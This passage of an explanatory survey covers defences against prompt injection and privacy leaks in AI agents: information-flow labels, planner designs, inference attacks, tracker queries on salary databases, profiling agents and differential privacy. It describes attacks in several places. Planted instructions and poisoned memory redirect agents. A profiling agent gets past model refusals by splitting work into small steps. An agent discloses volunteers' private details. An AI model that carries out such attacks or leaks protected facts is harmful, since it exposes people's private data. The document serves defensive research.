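| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four settings, FIDES's task completion rate was 8 percentage points higher than that of an ordinary planner under the same checks, but 34 points lower than that of one with no protection. With o1, an OpenAI reasoning model also from 2024, the lead over the ordinary planner under the same checks grew to 16 points.

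FIDES did worse than the ordinary planner on travel because many of those tasks use tools that the policies allow even in an untrusted context. Hiding data in variables brought no benefit there, and GPT-4o often used the variables incorrectly. This difficulty lowered task completion even with the checks off. FIDES's completion rate was then 23.7 points below the ordinary planner's with GPT-4o, but only 6.3 points below with o1.

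A better model cannot recover all the lost tasks, because some banking tasks ask the agent to follow the instructions in a file, which the first policy forbids when the file is untrusted. The test left out the restricted answer types in step 7 because few of AgentDojo's tasks needed them.

### Writing the plan before reading the data

FIDES builds on the dual-LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison published in 2023. In this pattern, a privileged model can use tools but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), applies the pattern more strictly. The privileged model turns the user's request into a complete program before the agent reads any data. Each value in the program carries a record of where it came from and who may receive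 it, and each tool has a policy about which values it accepts.

CaMeL's privileged model cannot revise the program after the emails arrive. If the director asks the assistant to "do whatever the lawyers' email asks", CaMeL cannot plan the task, because the steps are in the email. FIDES can let its planner read the email, but the context then becomes untrusted and the planner loses access to most consequential actions. CaMeL's policies can also express conditions that a comparison of labels cannot, such as requiring an account number to come from a particular source. As Girrens and Wang (2026) point out in *SPA*, the protection then depends on someone writing each tool's policy correctly.

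In a third design, the agent writes a series of short programs, and the system checks each one before running it. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) presents one such system, ELBA, built in Haskell. A Haskell program's type shows which effects the program can have, such as writing a file or sending a message. The developer specifies the permitted type, and the compiler rejects any program that does not fit it.

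In one example, an agent is allowed to add entries to a bibliography only if they come from a particular database. The developer defines a type for trusted entries, and only the function that queries the database can create a value of that type. The agent can sort and filter the entries, but the compiler rejects a program that writes an invented entry to the file. In a test on 100 topics, none of ELBA's 925 citations were incorrect, compared with 19 of 1,002 from an ordinary agent with web search.

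ELBA tracks information flow with LIO, an existing Haskell library. LIO gives each running program a label that becomes more restrictive as the program reads more data, and checks this label before every action. ELBA can run one step separately and return the result sealed, so the main program's label does not change. The step can still use any tools its own label permits, whereas the quarantined model in Willison's pattern has no tools. When a step reads untrusted text, its privileges fall to those of the text's source, which automates the rule of thumb that David C passes on.

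Zhou and colleagues compared ELBA with CaMeL on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, using Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and GPT 5.4. With policies on and no attack, ELBA completed 8 to 10 of the 21 tasks, depending on the model, and CaMeL completed 4 to 6. With an attack added to the data, ELBA completed the task in 40 to 52 of 105 runs, and CaMeL in 22 to 30. ELBA took about three times as long as CaMeL because it has the model write new programs as data arrive. Zhou and colleagues ran CaMeL themselves, and the two systems did not enforce identical policies, so the policies may explain part of the gap in completion rates.

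Even without policies, all four models resisted all 105 attacks in each test, so AgentDojo's standard attacks no longer show whether an agent is protected. To simulate an attack that fools the model every time, Zhou and colleagues changed ELBA so that any step that read a planted instruction received it as its task. Without policies, 16–42% of these attacks succeeded. With policies, none of the 735 attacks per model succeeded, but the share of tasks completed fell from 67–76% to 40–48%.

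### What the proof covers

A proof covers every attack that fits its assumptions, not just those tried in the tests. Costa and colleagues prove that their labelling enforces a property called explicit secrecy, which prevents secret data from being copied directly to places an observer can see. It does not prevent an observer from inferring something about that data from the agent's choice of action.

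Let d₁ and d₂ be two possible states of the stored data. Write d₁ =ₗ d₂ if they agree on everything the observer may see, so that they can differ only in secrets. When the agent runs, it takes some sequence of steps, and g is the function that describes the effect of that sequence on the stored data. Explicit secrecy requires that

if d₁ =ₗ d₂, then g(d₁) =ₗ g(d₂).

The same g appears on both sides, so the definition holds the agent's sequence of steps fixed and covers only whether secrets pass through it.

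Noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982), is stricter. It requires the observer to see the same thing in a complete run that starts from d₁ as in one that starts from d₂, even if the agent chooses different steps in the two runs.

A single email can show the difference. Suppose a caterer has sent the director a menu, and the assistant stores the text in a variable that only the director and the caterer may read. The director asks the assistant to read the merger plan and, if the closing date is in May, send the menu back to the caterer as a confirmation. Otherwise, the assistant should do nothing.

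Both policies permit the email because the request and the plan are trusted and the caterer may read his own menu. If the assistant sends the email, g adds the menu to the caterer's inbox, whatever else the plan contains; otherwise g changes nothing. g copies none of the plan in either case, so explicit secrecy holds. But noninterference fails because the caterer's inbox differs between the two cases. A caterer who knows about the arrangement can learn one bit from his inbox, namely whether the merger closes in May.

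The first policy keeps hidden instructions in untrusted text from setting up such signals. An attacker facing only the second policy could use these signals repeatedly to extract a secret one bit at a time, as with the two-answer method that defeats output filters.

Costa and colleagues explain that, to satisfy noninterference, an agent would essentially have to avoid every tool with publicly visible effects after using any tool that might return secret data. For example, the assistant could not order lunch after opening the merger plan. They consider explicit secrecy a practical compromise, and note that web browsers and TaintDroid, a system that tracks private data on Android phones, use the same approach.

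ELBA, a later system, has policies that block any web request after the agent has read sensitive data, because the request itself might reveal information. In *The LLMbda calculus* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands proved noninterference for a small programming language with built-in calls to a model.

The proof for FIDES also assumes that the model always gives the same output for the same input, and it does not cover timing and message sizes, which can reveal the topic of an encrypted conversation.

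### How labels accumulate

The main drawback of IFC comes from the rule that a model's output carries the labels of everything in its context. In an ordinary program, an engineer can often trace which inputs affected which output. A language model mixes all its inputs, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists separating them as an unsolved research problem. A system that cannot separate them has to assume that every sentence of the output might contain information from every document in the context.

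Suppose the director works with the assistant all morning in one conversation, and the documents enter its context directly.

| The assistant reads | Who may read the document | Who may receive what the assistant writes next |
|---|---|---|
| Handbook | Everyone | Everyone |
| Lawyers' email | Director, finance chief, lawyers | Director, finance chief, lawyers |
| Bank's letter | Director, finance chief, bank | Director, finance chief |
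| Merger plan | Director | Director |

If she now asks the assistant to write to the drivers about the canteen's opening hours, the second policy blocks the message, even though the hours come from the handbook. The set of permitted readers can shrink during the conversation but never grow. Integrity labels degrade even faster, because one untrusted email makes the whole context untrusted. This is why turning on the checks lowered the ordinary planner's success rate on AgentDojo's Slack tasks from 93.3% to 20.0%.

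The director can start a new conversation with an empty context, but then she has to explain her work again. Variables help when the planner can do the task without seeing the data. Costa and colleagues classify 95% of AgentDojo's office tasks this way, but only 56% of its banking tasks. In the other tasks, the right actions depend on what the data contain.

### Counting only the inputs that mattered

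Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues proposed a looser rule in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (2024). Their system looks for a subset of the context that is enough to produce the answer, has the model rewrite the answer from that subset alone, and gives the new answer the subset's joined labels. For the message about the canteen, the subset would be the handbook page, so the message could go to everyone. According to Costa and colleagues, the rewritten answers are about as useful as the originals.

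Writing the answer again from a subset of the documents is safer than guessing which documents mattered, since the model cannot copy from a document that is no longer in its context. But a small leak could remain, because the system chooses the subset after examining the whole context, and the choice might depend on a secret. Siddiqui and colleagues suggested using their method in agents but did not develop the idea. RTBAS, a 2025 system for agents, estimates influence either from the model's internal attention scores or by asking another model. This estimate can be wrong, which makes the label wrong too.

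### Releasing data on purpose

Another remedy is declassification, in which an authorized person releases information to readers its label excludes. The estimate of the merged company's wage bill needs declassification because its label permits no readers. The company could authorize releasing one total to the director, on the grounds that it reveals no individual's salary.

A company can limit how much information each answer releases by restricting the answer's form, as FIDES does when it restricts an answer to yes or no. A choice among eight options carries at most three bits, while free text has no such limit. The company also has to limit the number of answers.

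Many useful releases are in free text, however, and someone has to judge whether the text is safe. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) automates this judgment with a system called FlowSeal. The paper first shows that outsiders can obtain private records through requests that resemble ordinary shared work, because the agent does not recognize that it is disclosing anything. These requests extracted between 43.8% and 75.6% of the protected items when one existing defence gave the agent detailed rules for obtaining consent.

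FlowSeal labels each record with its owner, and code that the agent cannot bypass intercepts every outgoing message. The message goes through if the owner has approved the recipient and is blocked if the owner has barred them. If the owner has done neither, FlowSeal sends the message and the relevant protected records to a separate model, which must answer "SAFE" or "BLOCKED". This model does not receive the conversation, so an outsider cannot argue with it directly.

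Shim and colleagues prove that no protected information reaches an unauthorized recipient unless the checker wrongly answers "SAFE". The theorem is useful because it reduces the problem to one component, but that component is a content filter with no proven limit on how often it fails. In tests, FlowSeal leaked at most 3.3% of the protected items and completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative. Most of the tests were simulations in which a language model judged what had leaked. Shim and colleagues also exclude prompt injection from their threat model, so FlowSeal supplements a system like FIDES but does not replace it.

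### Asking people less often

When a policy blocks an action, an agent can ask the user for approval instead of abandoning the task. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that earlier tests made IFC look worse than it is because they compared an agent that never asked for help with an unprotected agent that could do anything. Many companies already require a person to approve every consequential action, and people who see too many requests stop reading them. Labels can reduce the number of requests, because the agent has to ask only when a policy does not permit the action.

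Prudentia adds three features to FIDES. It shows the planner the labels and policies. It requires the planner, before opening a variable, to explain why it needs the contents and list the actions it intends to take. It also lets the planner ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data, which means vouching for it so that the system treats it as trusted. If an email contains ten tasks for the assistant, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions.

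Kolluri and colleagues tested Prudentia on AgentDojo with o3-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed without asking anyone.

| Agent | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

With o4-mini, another small model from 2025, Prudentia needed an average of 19.2 approvals to work through the whole benchmark, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but it completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). On WASP, a test for agents that use web browsers, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded, but the agent's only tasks were to post a comment or vote for a post.

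No people took part in these tests, so the researchers counted the requests and assumed that a user would approve the legitimate ones and reject the rest. The figures understate the risk of endorsement, because a user who vouches for an email after a quick look also vouches for any instruction hidden in it. Unlike a mistaken approval, which affects only one action, a mistaken endorsement affects every later action.

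Prudentia doesn't offer a general way to declassify confidential data. Kolluri and colleagues reason that whether private information should be shared depends on the situation, so the user should decide for each message.

### Agents that remember

Labels also have to persist between conversations. Suppose an attacker has changed the bank account number on a supplier's invoice. On Monday the payroll officer asks the assistant to save the invoice's details, and on Tuesday she asks it to pay the invoice. The attacker needs no hidden instruction, because the assistant will carry out the payment steps correctly but use the wrong account number.

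Girrens and Wang designed SPA for agents with this kind of memory. As in CaMeL, a model writes the complete plan before the agent uses any tool. The planning language has only six kinds of step, which makes it possible to check every flow of data before anything runs. SPA stores each result with its label, and on later days the planner sees a description such as "invoice from supplier" but not the contents. When Tuesday's plan retrieves the account number, it is still labelled as untrusted, so SPA rejects the payment.

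Because the plan contains every branch, SPA can also track what the choice of action reveals. In the caterer's case, the plan would read "if the date is in May, send the menu". The condition depends on the merger plan, so SPA gives the step that sends the menu the merger plan's label and rejects the step.

SPA rejects an unsafe plan and does not let the model revise it. If it did, the model might keep adjusting the plan until an unsafe version passed. After a rejection, the user has to rephrase the request or do the job by hand.

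Girrens and Wang extended AgentDojo with tasks that span several requests. Attacks succeeded in 0.2% of these tasks and in none of the original ones. When a later request needed an earlier result that was available, SPA retrieved it 89.9% of the time, so hiding the contents from the planner prevented little reuse. The loss of utility came from the integrity checks, which rejected many legitimate plans for using outside data in a consequential action.

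The next table compares the share of tasks each system completed when nobody was attacking, with its checks off and on. The first two rows are averages over AgentDojo's four settings.

| System | Model | Tasks | Checks off | Checks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planner with labels | GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 84% | 42% |
| FIDES | GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 61% | 50% |
| CaMeL | Opus 4.8 | AgentDojo, Slack only | 76% | 29% |
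| ELBA | Opus 4.8 | AgentDojo, Slack only | 76% | 43% |
| SPA | Not compared | AgentDojo | 53% | 29% |
| SPA | Not compared | Tasks spanning several requests | 63% | 35% |

The systems use different models and policies, so the rows can't be used to rank them. They do show that the checks still limit newer models, since Opus 4.8 is much more capable than GPT-4o and the checks still stop it from completing a large share of its tasks. Companies could recover some of these tasks by letting a person approve the blocked actions.

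All these systems depend on correct labels, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts the labels and the software that enforces them among the parts a company has to trust. FIDES, for example, infers who may read an email from its address lines, but the recipients may since have shared it more widely. Even with correct labels, the assistant can deduce the merger from documents open to everyone and tell an employee, because the join of those documents' labels is also open to everyone.

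## Inferring protected facts from data the model may read

Suppose an employee's assistant can open only documents that all staff may read, and she asks it whether anything unusual is going on. The room bookings show that the company's lawyers have the boardroom for most of April. The visitor list names four people from Alder, a haulage firm, and a new travel rule keeps every director in the country during May. The assistant answers that the company is probably buying Alder, even though every permission and label was correct and nobody opened the merger plan.

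### Inference and aggregation

Researchers met this difficulty in the 1970s, in databases that published statistics about people, and again in the 1980s, in databases that held both secret and unclassified records. They distinguish two problems. In the inference problem, a reader deduces a protected fact from data they are allowed to see, as the employee did with the merger. In the aggregation problem, a collection of items is more sensitive than any item in it. The usual example is an intelligence agency that may give out one person's phone number but keeps the whole directory secret. In the imaginary company, any employee may look up which driver serves a customer, but a competitor would pay for the complete list.

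The two problems need different remedies. The company can protect the customer list by limiting lookups to, for example, 50 a day, and the program that enforces the limit does not need to understand the data. Such a limit would not protect the merger, which three documents were enough to reveal. Somebody has to notice that those documents point to it. Teresa Lunt, in *Aggregation and Inference: Facts and Fallacies* (1989), warned against confusing the two problems and argued that careful database design could solve many cases. For example, a company can show employees a list of names and a list of salaries but restrict the table that connects them.

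Recent work on AI agents often merges the two again. For example, *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) uses the term "aggregation inference" for both.

### Two averages and one salary

Some inferences are certain. Suppose the payroll database refuses to show the employee any single salary but gives her the average for any group of at least five people. She asks for the average pay of the ten drivers and gets 31,000. She then asks for the average pay of drivers hired before this year. Nine of the ten qualify, and their average is 30,500. The rest is subtraction:

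10 × 31,000 − 9 × 30,500 = 310,000 − 274,500 = 35,500

She learns that the driver who joined this year earns 35,500, even though both questions obeyed the rule. Rounding the averages gives only limited protection. If the database rounds to the nearest 100, the totals she gets by multiplying each average by the size of its group can be wrong by 500 and 450, so she still knows the salary to within 950.

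Dorothy Denning, Peter Denning and Mayer Schwartz showed in *The Tracker* (1979) that a minimum group size rarely prevents such attacks. A tracker is an extra condition that pads a forbidden small group until it is large enough to ask about. Let q(G) be the total pay of a group G, let C be the one person whose salary the employee wants, and let T be some large group, such as everyone who joined before 2020. Then

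q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − q(T) − q(not T).

The two totals with a plus sign together include C's salary twice and everyone else's once. The two with a minus sign together include every salary once, so subtracting them leaves only C's salary. The employee does not need to know whether C belongs to T. If the four totals for the warehouse manager are 681,000, 590,000, 620,000 and 590,000, the manager earns 61,000. T works as a tracker if it contains at least twice the minimum number of people and leaves at least that many outside, which is easy to arrange in most databases.

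In 1979 an attacker had to know this method. An assistant that writes its own database queries might now carry out the attack without anyone intending it, because an agent often looks for another way to get the answer when its first query fails.

### Knowledge from outside

The statistician Tore Dalenius proposed in 1977 that a published database should reveal nothing about a person that someone could not learn without it. Cynthia Dwork proved in *Differential Privacy* (2006) that no useful release of data can meet this standard.

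Suppose a colleague knows that the warehouse manager earns 30,000 more than the average driver. Once the company publishes the drivers' average salary, 31,000, the colleague can work out that the manager earns 61,000. The manager isn't a driver, so the published average didn't include the manager's salary.

The general proof works in a similar way. A useful release has to contain information its readers could not have predicted. Call this information w, and let s be any secret number. Suppose an attacker already holds z = s + w. While w is completely unpredictable, z reveals nothing about s, since every value of s remains possible. Once the release reveals w, the attacker subtracts it from z and gets s. So for every useful release, there is some outside knowledge that would let an attacker learn a secret from it. The full proof also covers releases that are only partly unpredictable or that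 contain random errors.

The proof shows that a data holder can't promise that nobody will learn anything about you from the data. It doesn't show how often an attacker will have the right outside knowledge, and the sum z is an artificial case. Dwork concluded that a data holder should make a weaker promise, that a reader will learn almost the same things whether or not your record is included.

### When a guess counts as a leak

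The subtraction gave the employee an exact salary, but the evidence about the merger only made it more likely. Suppose she put the chance of a purchase at 2% before she saw the bookings, the visitor list and the travel rule. If this evidence is 20 times as likely when the company is buying Alder as when it isn't, her odds rise from 2:98 to 40:98, a probability of 29%. If she now tells her friends that a merger is coming, she will be right, but she was guessing, and a test that counts only correct answers would give her the same score as someone who had opened the plan.

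Wrong guesses can also do harm, but leakage tests usually ignore them. A manager who wrongly concludes that an employee is ill may pass her over for promotion.

Whether something leaked depends on the comparison. The assistant would have given the same answer if the merger plan had never existed as a document, so by that comparison the plan did not leak. But the employee knows more than she did before, so some information about the merger reached her. She could also have read the three documents herself, so the assistant mainly saved her time. A company should decide which comparison matters to it before it measures leakage.

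### Personal details in ordinary text

In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab, Mark Vero and colleagues tested how much language models can infer about people from their everyday writing. They gave models the comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked for attributes such as location, age, income and occupation. They then compared the answers with labels from people who had read the profiles and made careful guesses. GPT-4's first guess matched the label 85% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched 95% of the time. It did this for about a hundredth of the cost of human readers and in less than a hundredth of the time.

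*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) repeats a well-known example from this line of research. Someone complains about waiting to make a "hook turn" on her commute and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. Melbourne is known for hook turns, and the series first appeared in 1990, so a model infers that she lives in Melbourne and is between 45 and 50. These are good guesses, but the age could be wrong because she may have watched a repeat.

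Chen and colleagues built IcebergExplorer, an agent that assembles profiles of people from public web pages, starting with a person's full name and employer or university. A language model writes search queries and scores the search result previews to decide which pages to open. It extracts facts, images and links from those pages, then adds, corrects or deletes entries in the profile. Finally, it looks for conclusions that no single page contains, notes what is missing, and writes new queries.

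The researchers tested it on 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part, and people checked every fact.

| Who compiled the profile | Facts per person | Facts that were accurate | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 15.4 | 100% | 18 min |
| GPT-4o with web search and reasoning | 9.2 | 92% | 5 min |
| IcebergExplorer with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.9 | 93% | 21 min |
| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4.1 | 100.7 | 79% | 14 min |

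A profile made with Gemini 2.5 Pro cost less than $3. The agent found about six times as many facts as the human experts but made more mistakes. With GPT-4.1, its accuracy ranged from 21% to 100% across the categories of sensitive information in which it found anything.

Academics leave an unusually large public record, so Chen and colleagues repeated the test with 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations. Using GPT-4.1, the agent found about 68 facts per person in six minutes. The volunteers checked their own profiles and confirmed 92% of the facts.

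Much of this is aggregation. In the test on the computer scientists, most of the facts were achievements and online accounts, which a web page often states outright. But the agent also inferred a weekly commute between two cities, the location of the family home and an estimate of income from the places and times in one volunteer's hobby posts. The volunteer confirmed all of this, and no single post contained it.

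Permission checks do not apply here, because anyone may read the pages. The models' own refusals helped little. Gemini 2.5 Pro's built-in research mode refused every request for a profile, but the same model refused only 3% of the time when IcebergExplorer divided the work into small steps. Chen and colleagues then added an instruction to refuse privacy-related tasks, which blocked 7% of the reasoning steps with GPT-4o and nothing with the other models. Hidden text that people might plant on their own pages to confuse the agent worked at most 0.23% of the time.

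### Harmless data held by different agents

Companies increasingly give separate agents separate data, following the principle of least privilege. But someone who questions several agents can combine their answers to infer protected facts. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) measures how often this works.

In one of their examples, one agent can match customer numbers to names, another can look up the purchases under each number, and a third has access to insurance claims. An attacker who questions all three learns that John has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, and that he has no diagnosed heart condition. The attacker concludes that John is worried about his heart. None of the agents holds this information, and it is only a plausible guess, since John may have bought the monitor for his father. The researchers could define it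 as true because they wrote the scenarios.

Patil and colleagues built 119 such scenarios. They included harmless conclusions that also require several agents, because otherwise a defence that refuses everything would look perfect. The attacker was Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, and it received a correct plan of which questions to ask, so the results approximate an upper limit on what a real attacker could do.

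When Qwen3-32B also ran the agents that held the data and received no information about which combinations were sensitive, 31% of the attacks failed. The same share of harmless tasks failed, so the agents gave no protection, and the attacks that failed did so for the same reasons as any other task. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no protection either, with 34% of attacks and 34% of harmless tasks failing. GPT-5 detected some of the danger by itself, and 70% of the attacks on it failed, compared with 36% of the harmless tasks.

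### What an assistant's messages give away

An assistant can also disclose clues that let someone else infer a protected fact. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that books a hotel for a user with diabetes. The assistant never mentions the illness, but it asks for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. The person arranging the trip can guess from these requests that the user has diabetes.

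Huang and colleagues wrote memories for ten imaginary users. They added three records to each user's memories that pointed to one sensitive attribute, such as an illness, a religion or money trouble. The assistant then answered a routine message about travel, meals or a meeting. A second model, which could see only the reply, guessed up to three times about the user. The researchers counted only cases in which the task did not require the sensitive information.

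They also ran each task with the sensitive records removed and subtracted the guesses that were still correct. This is the right baseline because some people would guess "low income" from any message about travel costs.

The table shows the results when the assistant had an instruction to include only the personal details that the recipient needed.

| Model | Attribute stated outright | Attribute guessed first time, above the baseline | Tasks completed |
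|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0% | 21.0% | 94.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.9% | 14.6% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.0% | 91.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.9% | 23.9% | 96.2% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 14.7% | 33.4% | 94.8% |

With the instruction, a search of GPT-6.1 Sol's replies for forbidden words would have found nothing, although about one case in five revealed the attribute. Without the instruction, the model stated the attribute outright in 10.3% of cases and a reader could guess it in 35.8%. The instruction was therefore much better at preventing plain statements than clues.

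Two features of the test raise the numbers. Huang and colleagues counted a leak if any of five replies to the same message revealed the attribute, so a single reply leaks less often. They also counted a statement as plain only if it used a word from a short list. For Judaism, the list was "Jewish", "Judaism" and "Jew", so a request for a certified kosher meal counted as an indirect clue, though many people would say it states the fact.

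Deleting each attribute's name and synonyms from the records in memory made little difference when surrounding details, such as a list of diabetic supplies, remained. Readers guessed the attribute in 20.6% of GPT-6.1 Sol's cases, down from 21.0%. A system that tracked labels would have blocked these replies, because the hotel may not read the user's medical records, but it would also have blocked the booking. Huang and colleagues suggest removing unneeded records before the assistant starts writing, but they did not test this.

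### How common inference is among real leaks

These experiments were designed to detect inference, so they cannot show how much of the overall privacy problem inference accounts for. Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence in *PrivacyFlow*. They first observed an ordinary agent, OpenClaw running on GPT-5.4 mini, as it carried out 240 simulated office and household tasks. The agent violated privacy in 87 of them, most of which it completed successfully.

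The most common failure was direct disclosure. For example, the agent told a food bank's coordinator about a volunteer's recovery from addiction. Fewer failures came from inference, though the researchers do not say how many. In one, the agent told an employee to preserve the contents of his workstation, from which he could infer that he was under investigation.

A company whose assistant still states secrets outright should fix that first. As direct disclosure becomes rarer, inference will account for a larger share of the remaining leaks, as it did in the test of GPT-6.1 Sol.

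### Remembering past questions

A database can block trackers by keeping a record of its answers and checking whether each new answer, combined with earlier ones, would reveal a protected value. For totals and averages, each answer is an equation, and the database refuses a question if the equations would determine any single salary. It would have given the employee the average salary of the ten drivers and refused the average of the nine.

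A refusal to answer can itself reveal the secret. Suppose a database answers questions about the highest salary in a group unless the answer would expose someone's salary. An employee asks about Ann, Ben and Carl and is told 61,000. She then asks about Ann and Ben. If either of them earned 61,000, the database could safely say so. It refuses, so Carl must earn 61,000. Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim solved this in *Simulatable Auditing* (2005) by having the database decide whether to answer without looking at the data. It refuses if answering would expose someone under any set of salaries consistent with its earlier answers. The employee could have predicted the refusal herself, so she learns nothing from it. As a result, the database also refuses many questions it could have answered safely.

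An audit has other drawbacks. Once one user has received the average for all ten drivers, nobody else can have the average for the nine, even for a good reason, unless the database audits each user separately. If it does, two users can request one average each and combine them to work out the remaining driver's figure.

An agent that audits conversations in ordinary text has to use judgment because there are no equations to solve. Patil and colleagues tested several ways of doing this. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the percentage of attacks that failed and the second is the percentage of harmless tasks that succeeded.

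| What the agents used | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own data only | 31 / 69 | 34 / 66 | 70 / 64 |
| A list of sensitive combinations | 36 / 76 | 34 / 67 | 76 / 64 |
| The list and past questions | 30 / 64 | 39 / 74 | 92 / 64 |
| The same, and an estimate of what the questioner knows | 89 / 57 | 97 / 53 | 94 / 62 |
| The list and past questions, with several votes by one agent | 97 / 57 | 93 / 61 | 81 / 66 |
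| Shared records of past questions, with a vote by all agents | 86 / 70 | 90 / 70 | 88 / 66 |

A record of past questions helped GPT-5 a great deal but did little for the weaker models, which apparently could not tell what the answers would reveal together. The weaker models improved when the prompt made them estimate what the questioner already knew, but they then refused more harmless requests.

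Patil and colleagues favour the shared record, in which any one agent can block an answer. With Gemini and GPT-5, however, its average of the two percentages was only three or four points higher than that of repeated votes by a single agent, and with Qwen3-32B it was no higher. With 119 scenarios, differences this small could be due to chance. A shared record also brings together the fragments that the company had separated, so anyone who breaks into it no longer has to question the agents one by one.

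All the defences that worked well with the weaker models relied on a list of sensitive combinations. To keep the merger secret, someone would have had to foresee that the combination of room bookings, visitors and travel rules belonged on that list.

### Adding noise

Dwork's weaker promise has an exact form, differential privacy. Let D and D′ be two databases that are identical except for one person's record, and let M be a program that answers questions with some randomness. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible answers,

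Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of any answer. With ε = 0, no record has any influence, so the answers contain no information about anybody. With ε = 1, the probabilities can differ by up to a factor of e, about 2.7.

Suppose an attacker knows everyone else's salary and thinks it equally likely that the new driver earns 30,000 or 35,500. With ε = 1, one answer can raise his confidence in the true figure from 50% to at most 73%. With ε = 0.1 the limit is 52.5%, and with ε = 5 it is over 99%, which gives almost no protection. The guarantee holds no matter how clever the attacker is or what else he knows.

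If no salary exceeds 100,000, a database can publish a group's total pay with ε = 1 by adding a random amount, typically about 100,000 in either direction. The tracker then fails because the employee who subtracts one noisy total from another gets a result that is typically wrong by 150,000. The method suits large groups. The average for ten drivers is wrong by about 10,000, which makes it useless to the payroll officer, but the average for 1,000 people is wrong by only about 100.

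Each further answer weakens the guarantee, and the values of ε add up. Two answers with ε = 1 give a total of 2, which can raise the attacker's confidence to 88%. Someone who could ask the same question a thousand times would average the noise away. The database therefore needs a limit on total ε and must stop answering once that limit is reached.

Differential privacy permits some inferences by design. A colleague who knows that a manager earns 30,000 more than the average driver can still estimate the manager's salary from the drivers' published average, because that average would be almost the same without any particular driver's data.

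Differential privacy would do little to hide the merger, because the guarantee concerns one record and the merger left traces in perhaps 20 bookings, visits and expense claims. For 20 records the limit becomes e^20, or about 485 million, which is too high to give any practical protection. An assistant asked to summarize a document also cannot add noise to it the way a database adds noise to a total. Developers can apply the same definition to training a model, where the protected record is a training example.

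### Limiting the information released

A company can also cap the total amount its model's answers reveal about each secret. *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea, following the earlier work on combining permitted answers. It measures a leak by how far the model's answers change what an attacker believes about a forbidden question, even if each answer is harmless on its own. In its experiments, splitting a dangerous question into harmless ones extracted more forbidden knowledge than ordinary jailbreaks did.

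Information theory supplies the unit. If S is the secret and A the answers, the information released is

I(S; A) = H(S) − H(S | A),

where H(S) is the uncertainty about S before the answers, in bits, and H(S | A) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the employee has 32 equally likely candidates for the company in the merger plan, her uncertainty is 5 bits. A budget of 2 bits would leave her with 3, the equivalent of eight candidates.

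Such a budget is an average, so it can hide a serious leak. A system that revealed the name to one person in a hundred and told the others nothing would release only 0.05 bits on average. Differential privacy avoids this weakness because it limits the worst case.

Measuring the leakage is harder. The company has to know what the employee already believed, because if she had narrowed the list to two names, a single bit would give her the answer. It also has to estimate how much a paragraph of ordinary prose reveals about a secret that the paragraph does not mention. Glukhov, Han and colleagues prove that any defence that enforces a limit on leakage must sometimes withhold useful answers.

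### Checking what a recipient could deduce

PrivacyFlow, which Staab and colleagues built after their pilot study, uses a language model to predict what recipients could infer from the information an agent sends. Before the agent acts, the model drafts a plan, lists every piece of information the plan would send, notes what each recipient already knows, and works out what each could newly conclude. This last step is meant to catch cases like one from the pilot study, in which an agenda that mentioned "remediation actions" revealed a confidential audit to the manager under review. The system treats any such conclusion as if the agent were about to send it, then carries out the plan, revises it, blocks it or asks the user.

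The researchers tested PrivacyFlow on 5,873 tasks arranged in 986 sequences. The next table shows results for four of the six models, first without PrivacyFlow and then with it. The task score runs from 0 to 1.

| Model | Sequences with no privacy violation | Average task score | Tasks in which PrivacyFlow consulted the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 53% → 75% | 0.97 → 0.94 | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% → 82% | 0.85 → 0.76 | 21% |
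| GPT-5.4 | 38% → 75% | 0.92 → 0.77 | 89% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 15% → 70% | 0.90 → 0.72 | 63% |

A short instruction to preserve privacy barely helped in this test, and it made Gemini 3.8 Flash slightly worse. The same model had responded well to an instruction in Huang and colleagues' experiment, but that instruction was more specific and the tasks were simpler. In the longer sequences, an agent had to find the relevant facts among many emails and notes and work out from the situation who was entitled to know them.

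With Gemini 3.8 Flash, PrivacyFlow took nearly four times as long as an ordinary agent and used almost three times as many tokens. GPT-5.4 consulted the user so often that it can hardly be called autonomous. Another language model simulated the user and approved most plans, and a language model also judged each leak.

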